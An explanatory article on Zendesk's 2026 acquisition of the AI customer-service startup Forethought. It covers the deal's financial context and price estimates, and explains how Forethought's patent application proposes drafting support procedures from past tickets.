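# Zendesk's acquisition of Forethought

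## The two companies and the agreement of March 2026

Zendesk, a San Francisco company, makes software that other organisations use to answer their customers. In March 2026 it bought Forethought, a startup that makes AI agents for the same purpose. An AI agent here is software built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write text of its own) that converses with customers and can take actions in company systems, such as looking up an order. People employed to answer customers have long been called agents too, and are now called human agents. Zendesk paid cash for Forethought, described the purchase as its largest, and made strong claims alongside it about what AI agents can do.

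### What Zendesk sells and who owns it

Zendesk's main product is a help desk, the software a company uses to receive, assign and answer tickets. A ticket is the record of one customer request, from first message to closure, whether it came by email, chat or phone. Zendesk also sells software for call centres and for internal departments, such as IT and legal, that answer employees' questions. Since 2025 it has sold its AI agents, knowledge, workflow and quality tools together as the Resolution Platform. In November 2026 it introduced a newer set of products called the Outcome AI Platform.

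Zendesk has more than 80,000 customers in over 100 countries and more than 6,000 employees, according to its *Media Kit* (2026). About 1.7 billion people used its software in 2025 to reach a business, an employer or a government. At the end of that year, more than 20,000 customers, or roughly a quarter, were "AI customers". One user, the software company GitLab, publicly documents how its support staff work through Zendesk tickets.

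Three friends started Zendesk in Copenhagen in 2007, and its shares traded in New York from 2014. On 22 November 2022, a group of investors led by two private equity firms, Hellman & Friedman and Permira, took it private in a cash deal that valued it at about $10.2 billion, according to Zendesk (2022). S&P Global (2022) reported that a unit of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the Singaporean fund GIC had joined the group. Tom Eggemeier, until then a partner at Permira, became chief executive. The company was still private at the end of November 2026, when Tutova (2026) reported in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* that a second stock market listing was in prospect. Zendesk's claims are harder to check because a company without public shareholders publishes far less about itself, and most of the numbers come from Zendesk.

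### Forethought before the sale

K9 Ventures' *What you didn't know about TechCrunch Disrupt Winner Forethought AI* (2018), a post by one of Forethought's early investors, introduces the company's three founders. Deon Nicholas, a Canadian, studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Waterloo and twice reached the final of an international programming contest. Sami Ghoche, from Lebanon, wrote a Harvard thesis on a new algorithm for sorting text documents into clusters, which Forethought was using in 2018. Colm Doyle, from Ireland, had worked at Autonomy, a company that sold search software to businesses. Some later accounts omit Doyle. The Next Web's *Zendesk acquires Forethought in its biggest deal in two decades* (2026), for example, names only Nicholas and Ghoche as founders and says both were 24 when they started the company. Nicholas ran Forethought at first. In 2024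 Ghoche, previously chief technology officer, took over as chief executive, and Nicholas became executive chairman.

Sources give different starting years for Forethought. SiliconANGLE's *Zendesk announces deal to acquire customer support AI startup Forethought* (2026) gives 2017, while the company's press releases give 2018 as the year it launched. Both are probably right. *Forethought Funding History*, a page from the company-data aggregator Owler, lists a first investment of $650,000 in November 2017, and the public launch came the year after.

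On 7 September 2018 Forethought won Startup Battlefield, the contest for new companies at TechCrunch Disrupt in San Francisco, and received $100,000. Investors writing at the time described its product as a search tool that gave human agents the right information while they worked on tickets. K9 Ventures expected it to raise the productivity of support staff by 20 to 30%, and Village Global's *Announcing Forethought* put the gain at up to 30%. The Next Web describes the winning pitch as AI that could handle customer service conversations autonomously, but the investors' accounts are better evidence because they are earlier. A year after the contest, Forethought was promoting a podcast in which Nicholas discussed "augmentation" of employees versus their "replacement". It introduced AI agents later, with Autoflows (procedures in ordinary language that a language model carries out) in 2023 and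 a voice product in March 2025.

Sources differ on whether Forethought raised $115 million or $117 million in total from investors. Adding up the rounds mostly resolves the discrepancy. The amounts below come from Owler, except for the Series A figure, which comes from TechBuzz News' *Forethought AI raises 65 million Series C for customer service AI platform*.

| Round | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
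| Pre-seed | November 2017 | $0.65 million |
| Series A | October 2018 | $9 million |
| Series B | October 2020 | $17 million |
| Series C | December 2021 | $65 million |
| Series D | May 2025 | $25 million |
| Total | | $116.65 million |

Rounded up, that matches SiliconANGLE's figure of $117 million. The company's May 2025 press release gives "$115M" in one place and "$115M+" in another.

In the same release, Forethought named eight customers: Airtable, Grammarly, Cohere, Cotopaxi, Datadog, WordPress, Upwork and Roadie, a delivery firm owned by UPS. *Zendesk Acquires Agentic Startup Forethought to Push Customer Service Towards Autonomous Agents*, a later issue of the newsletter The AI Economy, lists UPS instead of Roadie. Airtable's co-founder Andrew Ofstad said that the AI agent resolved more than 60% of users' issues.

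Forethought also claimed to support more than a billion customer interactions a month, a figure that The Next Web repeated as fact. At the time of the Series C, Nicholas, in *We Just Raised $65M to Transform Customer Experiences with Human-Centered AI!*, put the figure at over 10 million interactions a year for more than 100 organisations. A billion a month is 12 billion a year, so the count would have grown 1,200-fold in about three and a half years. Zendesk, with its 20,000 AI customers, reported 788 million AI interactions for all of 2025, fewer than Forethought claimed for a single month. The two companies are presumably counting different things, and because Forethought's release did not define an interaction, the number is no guide to the startup's size.

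### A late parcel, twice

For example, a customer of an online shoe shop that uses Zendesk might email on Monday to ask why a parcel due on Friday has not come. The help desk creates a ticket with the status New, which changes to Open when a human agent receives it. The agent sees that the customer has two orders under way, writes back to ask which one is late, and sets the ticket to Pending, which means the agent is waiting for the customer. The customer's reply changes the status back to Open. The agent looks up the order in the shop's system, finds that the tracking stopped at a depot, and asks the carrier to look into it. While the carrier does so, the ticket is On-hold, a status that the customer never sees. When the parcel turns up, the agent gives the customer a new delivery date and sets the ticket to Solved.

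By default, Zendesk's help desk closes a ticket four days after it is solved, according to *About the ticket lifecycle and ticket statuses*. If the customer writes again before then, the ticket reopens and normally goes back to the same human agent. A reply after closure starts a new ticket that refers to the old one.

"Solved" means only that the agent has submitted a solution. The customer may not have agreed, or even replied. According to GitLab's *Zendesk Ticket Basics*, a ticket at GitLab becomes Solved automatically after waiting 20 days for the user's reply. The number of solved tickets is therefore not an exact count of solved problems, whether a person or software handled them.

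Suppose an AI agent receives Monday's email. The simplest kind of agent uses retrieval, which means it searches the shop's help articles for relevant passages and writes an answer from them. That works for many questions. In an account of how Zendesk uses its models, OpenAI gives the example of a customer who asks about payment options. The agent can ask where the customer lives, then retrieve the policy for that region. Retrieval is almost useless for the question about the parcel. The help articles may well promise delivery in three to five days, but the customer already knows that, and the information they want is in the order system.

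To get data from another system, the AI agent needs an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. In an example from Zendesk's *What is a custom integration?*, the AI agent sends the customer's email address to the shop's order system and gets back a list of past orders. The customer picks one, and the AI agent replies with the order's last known status and a tracking link. The AI agent can also use an API to change data, for instance to correct a delivery address.

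A procedure tells the AI agent when to send which request. It is a set of written instructions with the steps for handling one kind of customer request. According to Zendesk's *Getting started with AI agents*, the shop first defines "use cases", the topics its customers ask about, and the AI agent matches each incoming message to a use case and its procedure. Zendesk lists a few simple types of steps, including asking the customer a question, saving a detail from the answer, checking a condition and following the matching path, and calling an outside system.

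For the late parcel, the AI agent asks which order is meant, saves the answer, fetches the status and checks it. If the parcel is on its way, the customer gets the tracking link within seconds and the conversation may end there. If the tracking has stopped, the next step depends on what the shop has prepared. A procedure might include a path for stalled parcels, with an integration that can send a replacement. If there is no such path, the AI agent should escalate, which means handing the conversation to a human agent. Zendesk's software can pass on the full context so that the customer does not have to begin again, and the human agent takes over at roughly the point of the call to the carrier in the first version of the story. Customers can also request escalation themselves. On one of its channels, Zendesk offers a button labelled "No, I still need help", and confirming that choice sends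 the ticket to a human agent.

To make the quick answer possible, someone at the shop had to write the help articles, choose the use cases, anticipate that a parcel might stall, and connect the order system. Someone also has to update this work when the carrier or returns policy changes. Zendesk said Forethought's technology would help automate this upkeep.

### The agreement

Zendesk (2026) announced on 11 March 2026 that it had reached a definitive agreement to acquire Forethought and expected to close by the end of the month. It did not disclose the price. A spokesperson told The AI Economy that the deal was all cash and Zendesk's largest to date. Other outlets described it as Zendesk's largest acquisition in "two decades" or, in eCommerceNews' *Zendesk to acquire Forethought in agentic AI expansion* (2026), "almost two decades". Zendesk began in 2007, so these descriptions also mean its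 largest acquisition to date.

The purchase closed on 26 March, fifteen days after the announcement. Zendesk (2026) said the customary closing conditions and regulatory approvals were in place but did not name the regulators. It also said the acquisition enabled it to offer self-improving AI agents "immediately" and that customers would "soon" have access to Forethought's agents under the Zendesk name.

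Forethought's existing customers were to keep their service without interruption, and new customers would still be able to buy the product without using Zendesk's help desk. In 2018, K9 Ventures had recommended Forethought to support teams on Zendesk, Salesforce or Front as an addition to their existing help desk.

Ghoche was a little more measured than the buyer. The technology, Ghoche, in *The Next Chapter for Forethought*, wrote, "is now much closer to matching the vision", and more of the work "can happen reliably". Zendesk's announcement went further, with five claims that a customer, an analyst or a policymaker might want to test:

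1. The agents improve by themselves, by finding gaps in their workflows, generating new procedures and testing the changes before deployment.
2. They carry out complex work alone, designing procedures of many steps as well as executing them.
3. Zendesk's AI agents already settle more than 80% of interactions from start to finish, as a matter of routine and for a wide range of customers, while working alongside human agents.
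4. AI overtakes people in 2026, handling more service interactions than humans do, though Zendesk did not specify whether it meant its own customers or the whole industry.
5. The acquisition brings Zendesk's product roadmap forward by over a year.

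## Why Zendesk bought Forethought and what is known of the price

Zendesk had a commercial reason to want better AI agents quickly. For most of its history it has charged by the seat, a licence for one human agent to use the software, usually paid monthly. When an AI agent takes over part of the work, a customer needs fewer human agents and so fewer seats, which can reduce Zendesk's revenue.

### From 100 seats to 60

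Suppose a shop employs 100 human agents and pays Zendesk an illustrative $100 a month for each seat, or $120,000 a year. The shop then introduces an AI agent, lets its staff shrink to 60 people and gives up 40 seats. Zendesk now receives $72,000 a year, 40% less, although the shop's customers send as many requests as before.

Charging for each request that the AI agent settles could more than make up the loss. At $1.50 each, the price Tutova gives for resolutions bought in advance, Zendesk would need 32,000 resolutions a year to replace the $48,000. That is 800 a year for each lost seat, or about three per working day, and most human agents settle far more than that. If the 40 people had each settled 20 requests a day over 250 working days, the AI agent would now settle 200,000 a year, and Zendesk would bill $300,000. A buyer of that size would expect a discount, but even at a third of the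 price Zendesk would earn about twice what it lost.

Zendesk has about $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts. In The AI Economy's *Zendesk Says AI ARR Could Hit $400M to $500M in 2026* (2025), Eggemeier, Zendesk's chief executive, compared that with more than $20 billion of labour, which he regards as part of the market now open to software.

All this helps Zendesk only if its own AI agent handles the requests. If a shop keeps Zendesk's help desk but buys the AI agent from another company, Zendesk still loses the $48,000, and the other company bills for the 200,000 requests. Forethought sold such an agent, which worked on top of Zendesk's help desk and those of its rivals. By buying Forethought, Zendesk acquired a competitor's revenue and technology.

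Zendesk has been moving away from per-seat pricing for two years. It began charging for automated resolutions in August 2024 without knowing how the change would affect its income. "We're able to take risks like that as a private company," Eggemeier told Tutova. In November 2026 it introduced Zendesk Unlimited, a plan without seat fees in which the customer buys a budget to spend on outcomes. Unlimited is in early access and Zendesk still sells seat-based plans, but Eggemeier says the goal is "no-seat pricing".

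### The owners, the loans and the AI targets

Hellman & Friedman, Permira and their partners bought Zendesk for $10.2 billion in 2022. Only months earlier, according to Tutova, Zendesk's board had rejected an offer of $17 billion. The buyers put in $6.32 billion of common equity, according to Gulf Times' *Blackstone led group provides 5bn of debt for Zendesk*, and another $500 million came from preferred shares. Private lenders led by Blackstone committed about $5 billion more, consisting of a $3.75 billion loan, a $350 million credit line and a further loan of $750 million to $1 billion that Zendesk could draw later.

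Lenders usually decide how much to lend based on a company's profits, but Zendesk's lenders relied on its recurring revenue. *Latham Advises on Financings in Zendesk's US$10.2 Billion Acquisition by Investor Group* (2022), by the lenders' law firm, Latham & Watkins, describes the loan as the largest of its kind. A fall in seat revenue would therefore reduce the recurring revenue on which the loan was based.

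The debt was expensive at first. Bloomberg Law's *Private Lenders Set Yield on $5 Billion Zendesk Loans at 8.5%* (2022) gives an interest rate of 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark. An 8.5% yield on $3.75 billion is about $319 million a year. By the end of 2025, the margin above the benchmark had fallen to 5 points, according to the website bdcinfo's list of investments held by Blue Owl Capital, one of the lenders. If Zendesk still owed the full $3.75 billion, that margin alone would cost it $187.5 million a year, nearly as much as its AI products were bringing in. The loan is due in November 2028.

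Investors have become nervous about loans to companies that sell software by subscription. Private credit funds had lent these companies more than $500 billion by the end of 2025, according to BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026). KBRA DLD's *SaaS borrowers account for just 8% of 2025 private credit loans* (2026) lists a reduced need for paid seats among the ways AI threatens these borrowers. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo has already lost about $5 billion on Medallia, a customer feedback company it bought in 2021 with a loan based on recurring revenue. It is handing Medallia to the lenders, With Intelligence reports. Medallia's trouble started with rising interest rates, however, and Blue Owl's accounts show no sign of similar trouble at Zendesk. At the end of 2025, Blue Owl valued its part of the Zendesk loan at $109 million, slightly more than its cost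 of $108 million.

Zendesk expected to finish 2025 with about $200 million in recurring revenue from AI, up from nothing two years earlier. Eggemeier told the Brazilian business site NeoFeed that this counts only new products, such as AI agents, and leaves out older ones with an AI feature added. Zendesk's target for the end of 2026 is $400 million to $500 million, though often only the higher figure is quoted. Its target for 2028 is $1 billion.

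In May 2026, Zendesk gave its latest figure, announcing that AI bookings were on track to more than double, to over $400 million, in its fiscal year 2027. Bookings are the value of contracts signed during a period, while recurring revenue is the yearly value of all contracts in force. A three-year contract worth $3 million in total may add $3 million to bookings but only $1 million to recurring revenue, so the May figure doesn't prove that Zendesk will meet its target. Even if Zendesk meant recurring revenue, it was promising only the bottom of the range. To reach $1 billion in two years, AI revenue would have to grow by 58% a year from $400 million, or by 41% a year from $500 million.

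AI revenue can also grow quickly while the company hardly grows. An increase from $200 million to $500 million would add $300 million, but if Zendesk's other $1.8 billion in revenue fell by 15%, or $270 million, in the same year because customers gave up seats, total revenue would rise by only $30 million. The AI figure alone therefore doesn't show how much the company is growing. Eggemeier's other numbers need similar care. In December 2025 he spoke of five billion automated resolutions a year, more than six times the 788 million AI interactions that Zendesk reported for 2025.

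If Zendesk listed on the stock market again, it would have to publish audited accounts, which would settle much of this. A listing would also let the owners sell shares and could raise money before the loan falls due. So the owners have good reason to want fast AI growth soon, and buying a company with paying customers is one way to get it.

### What Forethought may have cost

The price is undisclosed, but Forethought is Zendesk's largest purchase, so it must have cost more than the $45 million Zendesk paid for the analytics company BIME in 2015. The Next Web gives that price and one other, $29.8 million for the live-chat firm Zopim in 2014. Forethought's price could be much higher than $45 million, because Zendesk kept the prices of most of its other deals private.

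In October 2021 Zendesk agreed to a far bigger purchase, that of Momentive, the owner of the survey service SurveyMonkey, for Zendesk shares worth about $28 per Momentive share, or roughly $4 billion in all (Momentive, 2021). Zendesk's shareholders voted the deal down in February 2022. "Largest acquisition" is therefore correct for completed deals, and the Momentive price does not indicate what Zendesk paid for Forethought.

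The totals that Zendesk has spent on acquisitions are more useful, because the largest purchase in a group must cost at least the group's average. Stone (2026), in *Zendesk's Forethought Acquisition*, counts seven deals in three years for over $500 million, including Forethought. The average is at least $71 million, so Forethought, as the largest, cost at least that much. Leggett (2026), in *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge*, counts over 15 deals since 2022, also for over $500 million. Spread over 16 deals, $500 million gives an average of $31 million, which is less than the price of BIME and so doesn't raise the minimum.

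Both counts may be right. Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, names seven companies, and the larger count may include small purchases of staff and technology. Zendesk made one such purchase in June 2026, when it bought the intellectual property of beams, a Berlin startup, and hired members of its team.

An upper limit is harder to find, since "over $500 million" could mean $510 million or $900 million. The AI Economy reported in March that Zendesk had invested $500 million in AI deals over two years, including Forethought. If that is exact, Forethought cost less than $500 million. Enterprise Times reports "almost $500m" over 18 months but does not say whether that includes Forethought. *Zendesk to buy Forethought in agentic AI expansion drive* (Williams, 2026) refers to "completing" nearly $500 million in deals over the same 18 months. Zendesk had not yet completed the Forethought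 purchase, so on a strict reading the sum covers only earlier deals. Enterprise Times counts five acquisitions in 2024 and 2025. If those five make up the sum, they cost nearly $100 million each on average, and Forethought, as the largest, cost more.

| Reading of the public statements | Lowest possible price | Highest possible price |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought cost more than BIME | $45 million | No limit |
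| Over $500 million for seven deals, with Forethought | $71 million | No limit |
| Over $500 million for 16 deals, with Forethought | $31 million | No limit |
| $500 million for seven deals, with Forethought | $71 million | Under $500 million |
| Nearly $500 million for five deals, without Forethought | Nearly $100 million | No limit |

The roughly $117 million that Forethought raised from investors does not narrow the range of possible prices, because a buyer may pay several times as much or much less. Startup investors often have the right to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything, so a sale for less than $117 million can still go through. Forethought's place on a 2022 Forbes list of likely future billion-dollar startups does not indicate the price either, because the list was a forecast.

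Prices of $150 million and $400 million are both consistent with every row of the table, so anyone who quotes a single figure without having seen the contract is guessing.

### Buying, building and the competition

Forethought was the latest of several companies Zendesk has bought to fill gaps in its product. Tymeshift makes software for scheduling support staff, and Klaus checks the quality of their answers. Local Measure added call-centre software, and HyperArc added analytics. In December 2025 Zendesk announced the purchase of Unleash, which searches a company's internal documents to help its employees. Eggemeier told NeoFeed at the time that at least two more acquisitions would follow in 2026.

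The Forethought deal is harder to explain because Zendesk already had AI agents from Ultimate, a Finnish company it bought in 2024. Zendesk was also selling AI products to 20,000 customers. With its own engineers and years of experience with support tickets, it could probably have built much of what Forethought offered. Forethought's agents also overlapped somewhat with Ultimate's.

Zendesk says that buying Forethought saved it more than a year. Outsiders cannot check this, because the announcement did not say when Zendesk would otherwise have finished the same features. Stone reports that Ryan McGrew, who manages Zendesk's AI agents, expected the deeper integration of the two products to take from several months to a year. Zendesk could sell Forethought's existing product immediately, but for customers who wanted a single combined system, the integration would use up part of the time saved.

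Many of Zendesk's rivals were also buying AI agent companies. Liz Miller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Zendesk acquires Forethought, eyes self-improving AI agents* (2026), thought such a purchase was hardly news in itself: "Everyone seems to be doing that from Salesforce to NiCE's acquisition of Cognigy." NiCE, which sells call-centre software, agreed in 2025 to pay about $955 million for Cognigy, a German maker of AI agents. On 1 April 2026, Salesforce completed its purchase of Qualified, whose AI agents talk to potential buyers on company websites.

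Miller was interested in Forethought's Browser Agent, released in 2025, which operates web-based software through the screen as a person would. This ability, which Zendesk calls computer use, matters for companies whose older systems have no API. If Zendesk lacked a good equivalent, the Browser Agent is a better argument for the purchase than the general promise of smarter agents.

Other competitors grew without a large purchase. Sierra, a startup that sells AI agents for customer service, reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue in late 2025, two years after it began. Zendesk's AI revenue was about twice as large, but Zendesk already had tens of thousands of customers to sell to. Decagon is another startup in the same business, and Stone describes Intercom, an older rival, as having rebuilt itself almost entirely around AI support. All three companies can sell an AI agent to a company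 that uses Zendesk's help desk, in which case Zendesk loses seats and gains nothing.

Forethought lets Zendesk do the same to others and earn money from companies that have never used its main product. Stone expects some of these companies to move to Zendesk's full platform once Forethought's agents have become part of their daily work.

The purchase is less likely to have given Zendesk a lasting technical lead. In May 2026 Leggett called Zendesk's AI features "strong, but not especially differentiated", and thought that vendors' features looked increasingly alike. Eggemeier himself said that the market was drawing in many competitors because so much labour was open to automation. The deal makes most sense as a way to keep pace, and to make sure that when a customer gives up 40 seats, the payments for the automated work go to Zendesk. How much more Zendesk gained depends on whether Forethought's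 software can write its own procedures from past tickets, which was the unusual claim in the announcement.

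## How Forethought turns past tickets into procedures

A company's staff can write Autoflows, Forethought's ordinary-language procedures, by hand. Forethought's more unusual idea is to have software write them from old tickets, which contain many examples of how the company's human agents handle each kind of request.

*System and Method of Automatically Generating a Natural Language Workflow Policy* (Ghoche, Man and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. It is a European patent application, EP 4740150, filed in July 2024 and published in May 2026. Its fourteen inventors include two of Forethought's founders, Ghoche and Nicholas. A patent application describes what a company wants to stop others from copying, which may not match what the company sells, and the patent office can still narrow or refuse the application.

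### From twelve tickets to a draft

The online shoe shop from the parcel example has thousands of old tickets, and the software first has to find the ones on the same topic. Ghoche and colleagues propose clustering, which means grouping texts by similarity. A common way to do this is to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real systems use hundreds of numbers per text or more, but with only two, "I want my money back" might become (0.9, 0.1), "How do I get a refund?" (0.8, 0.2) and "Where is my parcel?" (0.1, 0.9). The two refund messages are 0.14 apart, while the parcel question is at least 0.99 from either. The refund messages go into one group, although the only word they share is "I".

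According to the application, companies usually sort tickets into far fewer topics than this allows, perhaps 15. A category called "Payments" would mix refunds with declined cards, and one procedure would probably not suit both. Banks have a similar problem. In *Hierarchical Reason-of-Contact Detection in Retail Banking Customer Interactions via LLM-Driven Taxonomy Induction*, Mantri, Sriraja and colleagues describe banks' lists of contact reasons as fragmented and manually maintained, and use a language model to derive the topics from conversations instead.

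Suppose one of the shop's groups consists of the twelve invented refund requests below. On 1 June the shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30.

| Ticket | Month | Days since delivery | Shoes | What the human agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February | 12 | Unworn | Refunded |
| 2 | March | 45 | Unworn | Refunded |
| 3 | April | 52 | Unworn | Refunded |
| 4 | May | 8 | Loose sole | Asked for a photo, then refunded |
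| 5 | June | 20 | Unworn | Refunded |
| 6 | June | 41 | Unworn | Refused, citing the 30-day limit |
| 7 | July | 15 | Worn | Refused |
| 8 | July | 33 | Unworn | Refunded "as a one-off" |
| 9 | August | 5 | Loose sole | Asked for a photo, then refunded |
| 10 | August | 27 | Unworn | Refunded |
| 11 | September | 36 | Unworn | Refunded "as a one-off" |
| 12 | September | 10 | Worn | Refused |

The software then clusters the tickets again by the human agents' answers. That gives seven refunds for unworn shoes, two refunds for faulty shoes after a photo, two refusals for worn shoes and one refusal for lateness. It picks representative answers from these groups, and a language model infers the shop's procedure from those answers.

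The procedure depends heavily on which tickets the system picks. If ticket 10 represents the refunds for unworn shoes, the model's input includes a refund on day 27 and, in ticket 6, a refusal on day 41 that mentions the 30-day limit, so the model can write the correct rule. If ticket 3 represents them, the input includes a refund on day 52 and a refusal on day 41, which no single time limit can explain. Ticket 6 might also be left out, because some clustering methods discard items that have no close neighbours. The application's claims, the numbered statements that define the invention, don't specify how to choose the tickets.

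Say that ticket 6 does drop out. The model might then write this draft:

1. Ask for the order number and whether the shoes are unworn, worn or faulty.
2. Look up the order.
3. If the shoes are unworn, refund the price to the card that paid for them.
4. If they are faulty, ask for a photo of the fault, then refund the price to the same card.
5. If they are worn but not faulty, explain that the shop cannot take them back.

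The draft reads well but has no time limit. Under the claims, an administrator can select, customise and edit procedures, and here the administrator has to notice the omission. They change step 3 to cover only shoes delivered in the last 30 days, and add a sixth step for politely refusing later requests.

The procedure also needs access to the shop's systems. *Agent-S* (2025), a paper on automating written support procedures, classifies every step as either an interaction with the user or an API call. In the refund procedure, asking for the order number is an interaction, while looking up the order and paying the refund are API calls. Ghoche and colleagues write that software may also generate such calls from the representative tickets. For example, it could detect that human agents always looked up a delivery date from an order number, and propose a call that does the same. But a ticket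 doesn't normally contain the order system's address or access key, so someone at the shop would have to supply those. The application mentions generated calls in its summary, but none of its 20 claims covers generating them.

### A new request, and a gift

A customer now writes, "These boots pinch, can I have my money back?" The software recognises the topic and selects the refund procedure. According to a companion application, *System and Method for Autonomous Customer Support Chatbot Agent* (Ghoche, Man and colleagues, 2026), the language model then receives the text of the procedure, the conversation so far, a description of the actions it can take, and at least one message for the procedure, such as a sentence about how long refunds take. It may also receive "guard rail" prompts, which are standing instructions that limit what it does.

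The model asks for the order number and whether the customer has worn the boots. The customer gives the number and adds that they have only tried the boots on indoors. The procedure doesn't mention trying shoes on, so the model has to judge that this counts as unworn. It calls the order system, finds that the boots arrived 18 days ago, and calls the payment system. When that system confirms the refund, the model sends the shop's sentence about timing.

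After each call, the model reads the result and chooses the next step, so the conversation can take a different course each time. If the customer had included the order number in the first message, the model could have skipped that question.

The next customer received a pair of shoes as a birthday present ten days ago and has not worn them. They have the order number from the packing slip. The request meets every condition in step 3, but the refund would go to the friend who bought the shoes. None of the twelve tickets involved a gift, so the procedure doesn't mention gifts. The model might refund the friend, invent an offer of store credit, or escalate to a human agent, and only escalation is safe.

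According to Forethought's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI hands over a conversation when it determines that the customer needs a person. In the gift example, the model would first have to detect that a procedure does not fit, even though it seems to. The administrator can make this more likely with a general instruction, such as to escalate whenever the money would go to someone other than the customer. Forethought's *CX Leader's Guide to AI* advises buyers to insist on setting such rules themselves. It warns that buyers cannot govern the system if a vendor describes escalation as something "the AI learns over time" and cannot show the controls.

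### Decision trees and article search

Before Autoflows, Forethought sold a tool, introduced in *Announcing Workflow Builder*, for building each path by hand. This often produces a decision tree, in which each customer's answer leads to a fixed next step. A refund tree for shoes might branch on whether they are worn, whether they are faulty and whether they arrived in the last 30 days. Three yes-or-no questions allow up to eight paths, and a fourth, about gifts, allows up to sixteen, whereas adding the gift rule to an Autoflow takes one more sentence.

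Forethought (2023) said when it launched Autoflows that a customer could write one in minutes, compared with several days for a decision tree. Upwork, an early user, reported that customer satisfaction rose by up to 27% where Autoflows replaced selected workflows. That is the best result among cases Upwork chose, so the average gain was probably smaller.

Trees are more predictable, however. Salesforce, which offers both methods, explains that fixed logic follows the same path no matter how the customer phrases a request. A tree with a 30-day limit always refuses a refund on day 31, while a language model might approve it if the customer tells a sad story. Anyone can write an Autoflow in ordinary language, but writing a reliable one takes some skill because the wording matters. Forethought's *AI Mastery Series*, a set of training sessions for customers, calls clear structure and "explicit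 control language" essential.

Forethought's guide notes that an AI agent that only retrieves articles can explain the refund policy but cannot pay the refund. Nor could it look up the late parcel. At Grammarly, the guide reports, deflection (the share of requests that never reach a human agent) rose from 60% to 87%. The guide attributes a gain of only 5 to 10% to the API connections that let the AI agent act, which suggests that most of Grammarly's customers needed an answer rather than an action. The guide recommends starting with answers alone, because a customer who gets the wrong article can ask for a person.

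### How Zendesk's own agents differ

OpenAI (2025) describes Zendesk's own AI agents as a group of specialised components. One works out what the customer wants and asks questions if the request is unclear, and another answers from help articles. A third, the procedure compilation agent, converts the company's written rules into a structured flow. The procedure execution agent then carries it out by calling APIs and updating systems.

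For a refund, the shop would write its rules in ordinary language, as with an Autoflow, and Zendesk's software would show the planned steps before the AI agent went live. An administrator might notice in the preview that no step deals with late requests. In Forethought's companion application, the language model works out the procedure's details during the conversation, so it has more freedom and the administrator can inspect less beforehand. Zendesk's agents can also switch between procedures and fixed dialogues within one conversation, so a shop could keep a decision tree for the parts where it doesn't want the agent to use discretion.

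According to OpenAI's account from March 2025, when Zendesk was still piloting these agents, the company using them writes the procedures. Zendesk thus had its own way of carrying out procedures a year before it bought Forethought. Forethought could add software for the earlier stage, drafting the procedures from tickets.

### Which product writes the procedures

Six components of the Forethought suite that Zendesk now sells matter here.

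| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Solve | Converses with customers and carries out Autoflows |
| Triage | Tags tickets and sends them to the right team |
| Assist | Drafts replies and suggests steps for human agents |
| Discover | Finds gaps, and drafts help articles and Autoflows |
| Agent QA | Scores the work of human agents |
| AI QA | Scores conversations between AI agents and customers |

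Forethought says Discover writes the procedures. Solve carries them out, and Assist uses the same Autoflows to guide human agents through a case. Everything in the table except Solve is an add-on, so a company that buys only Solve gets the AI agent but not Discover. Buyers who want Forethought to write their procedures need a contract that includes Discover.

Forethought often describes its AI as trained on a customer's tickets, which can mean two things. For Triage, Forethought trains models on old tickets to tag new ones, and it is hard to inspect what these models have learned. An Autoflow, by contrast, is a text that an administrator can read and correct.

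The product pages broadly match the patent application. Forethought's *Autoflows for Solve*, an earlier page, advertises workflows that software generates from past conversations, brand preferences and user instructions, and that customers can then edit in ordinary language. The pages do not explain whether Discover groups tickets and answers the way Ghoche and colleagues describe. The application has no claim about software checking or repairing a procedure after launch, which a self-improving agent would need to do.

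Forethought's product documents describe setting up API calls manually. *Action Builder*, a help page for the older Workflow Builder, explains that an administrator enters the other system's address, the details to send and, if needed, an access token. They then run a test, choose which parts of the response to keep and save the call, which they can do only if the test succeeds. Forethought may have automated some of this for Autoflows, but Grammarly's support team still had to prepare its own systems and documentation before the AI agent could act.

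Customers say little about procedures that software wrote. Discover appears in one of the guide's four case studies, in which the outdoor clothing company Cotopaxi used it to find missing help articles. A customer quoted on Forethought's Discover page also talks about articles. In *Does The AI Training Model You Use Really Matter?*, a post on Forethought's blog, Thomas reports that the insurance company Qover configured its own Autoflows, which Thomas presents as an advantage because Qover kept control. On the review site G2, a head of customer experience describes building workflows with Forethought, including complex ones with many paths. None of these customers mentions using an Autoflow that Discover drafted, so their accounts are better evidence that Autoflows work when a person has written them.

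### How many tickets it takes

Forethought says in its FAQ that its AI "performs effectively" with at least 20,000 past tickets, but its actual requirement is 2,000 new email or chat tickets a month. Both figures apply to Forethought's AI in general, and the company gives no separate figure for drafting procedures.

Forethought's estimates of the time needed vary with what they measure. The Discover page gives a median of under 30 days to go live, and the list of common questions gives 30 to 90 days for most teams to be fully set up. According to the guide, most teams take six to twelve months to move from an AI agent that only answers questions to one that carries out tasks. The guide's figure is the relevant one for a buyer who wants automatic refunds. Grammarly went live in a week and a half, but its help articles were already in good order.

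The tickets also have to be good. A user who reviewed Forethought on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, advised others to make sure their old tickets were clean and to start with one clearly defined use. Forethought's guide suggests testing the help articles by asking whether a new employee could settle the most common requests using only those articles. If the employee would have to ask a colleague, the AI agent will get stuck at the same point.

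Thomas argues that using old tickets is worth the effort, citing Forethought's survey of more than 600 customer service professionals. Companies that had trained their AI on past tickets and customer records reported 38% higher deflection than the others, and average customer satisfaction of 84%, against 75%. But companies with well-kept records may be better run in other ways, and Forethought has an interest in the result. The survey also asked about training on tickets in general, so it is weak evidence that procedures written from tickets work well.

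### Where old tickets mislead

Rare requests are a problem even for a company with plenty of tickets. If 5% of the shoe shop's 20,000 tickets are about refunds, it has 1,000 examples. If one refund request in 500 involves a gift, only two of those will be gift refunds, and clustering may well discard both. At 2,000 tickets a month, the shop would get another gift refund only about every five months, so it is quicker for someone to write the rule.

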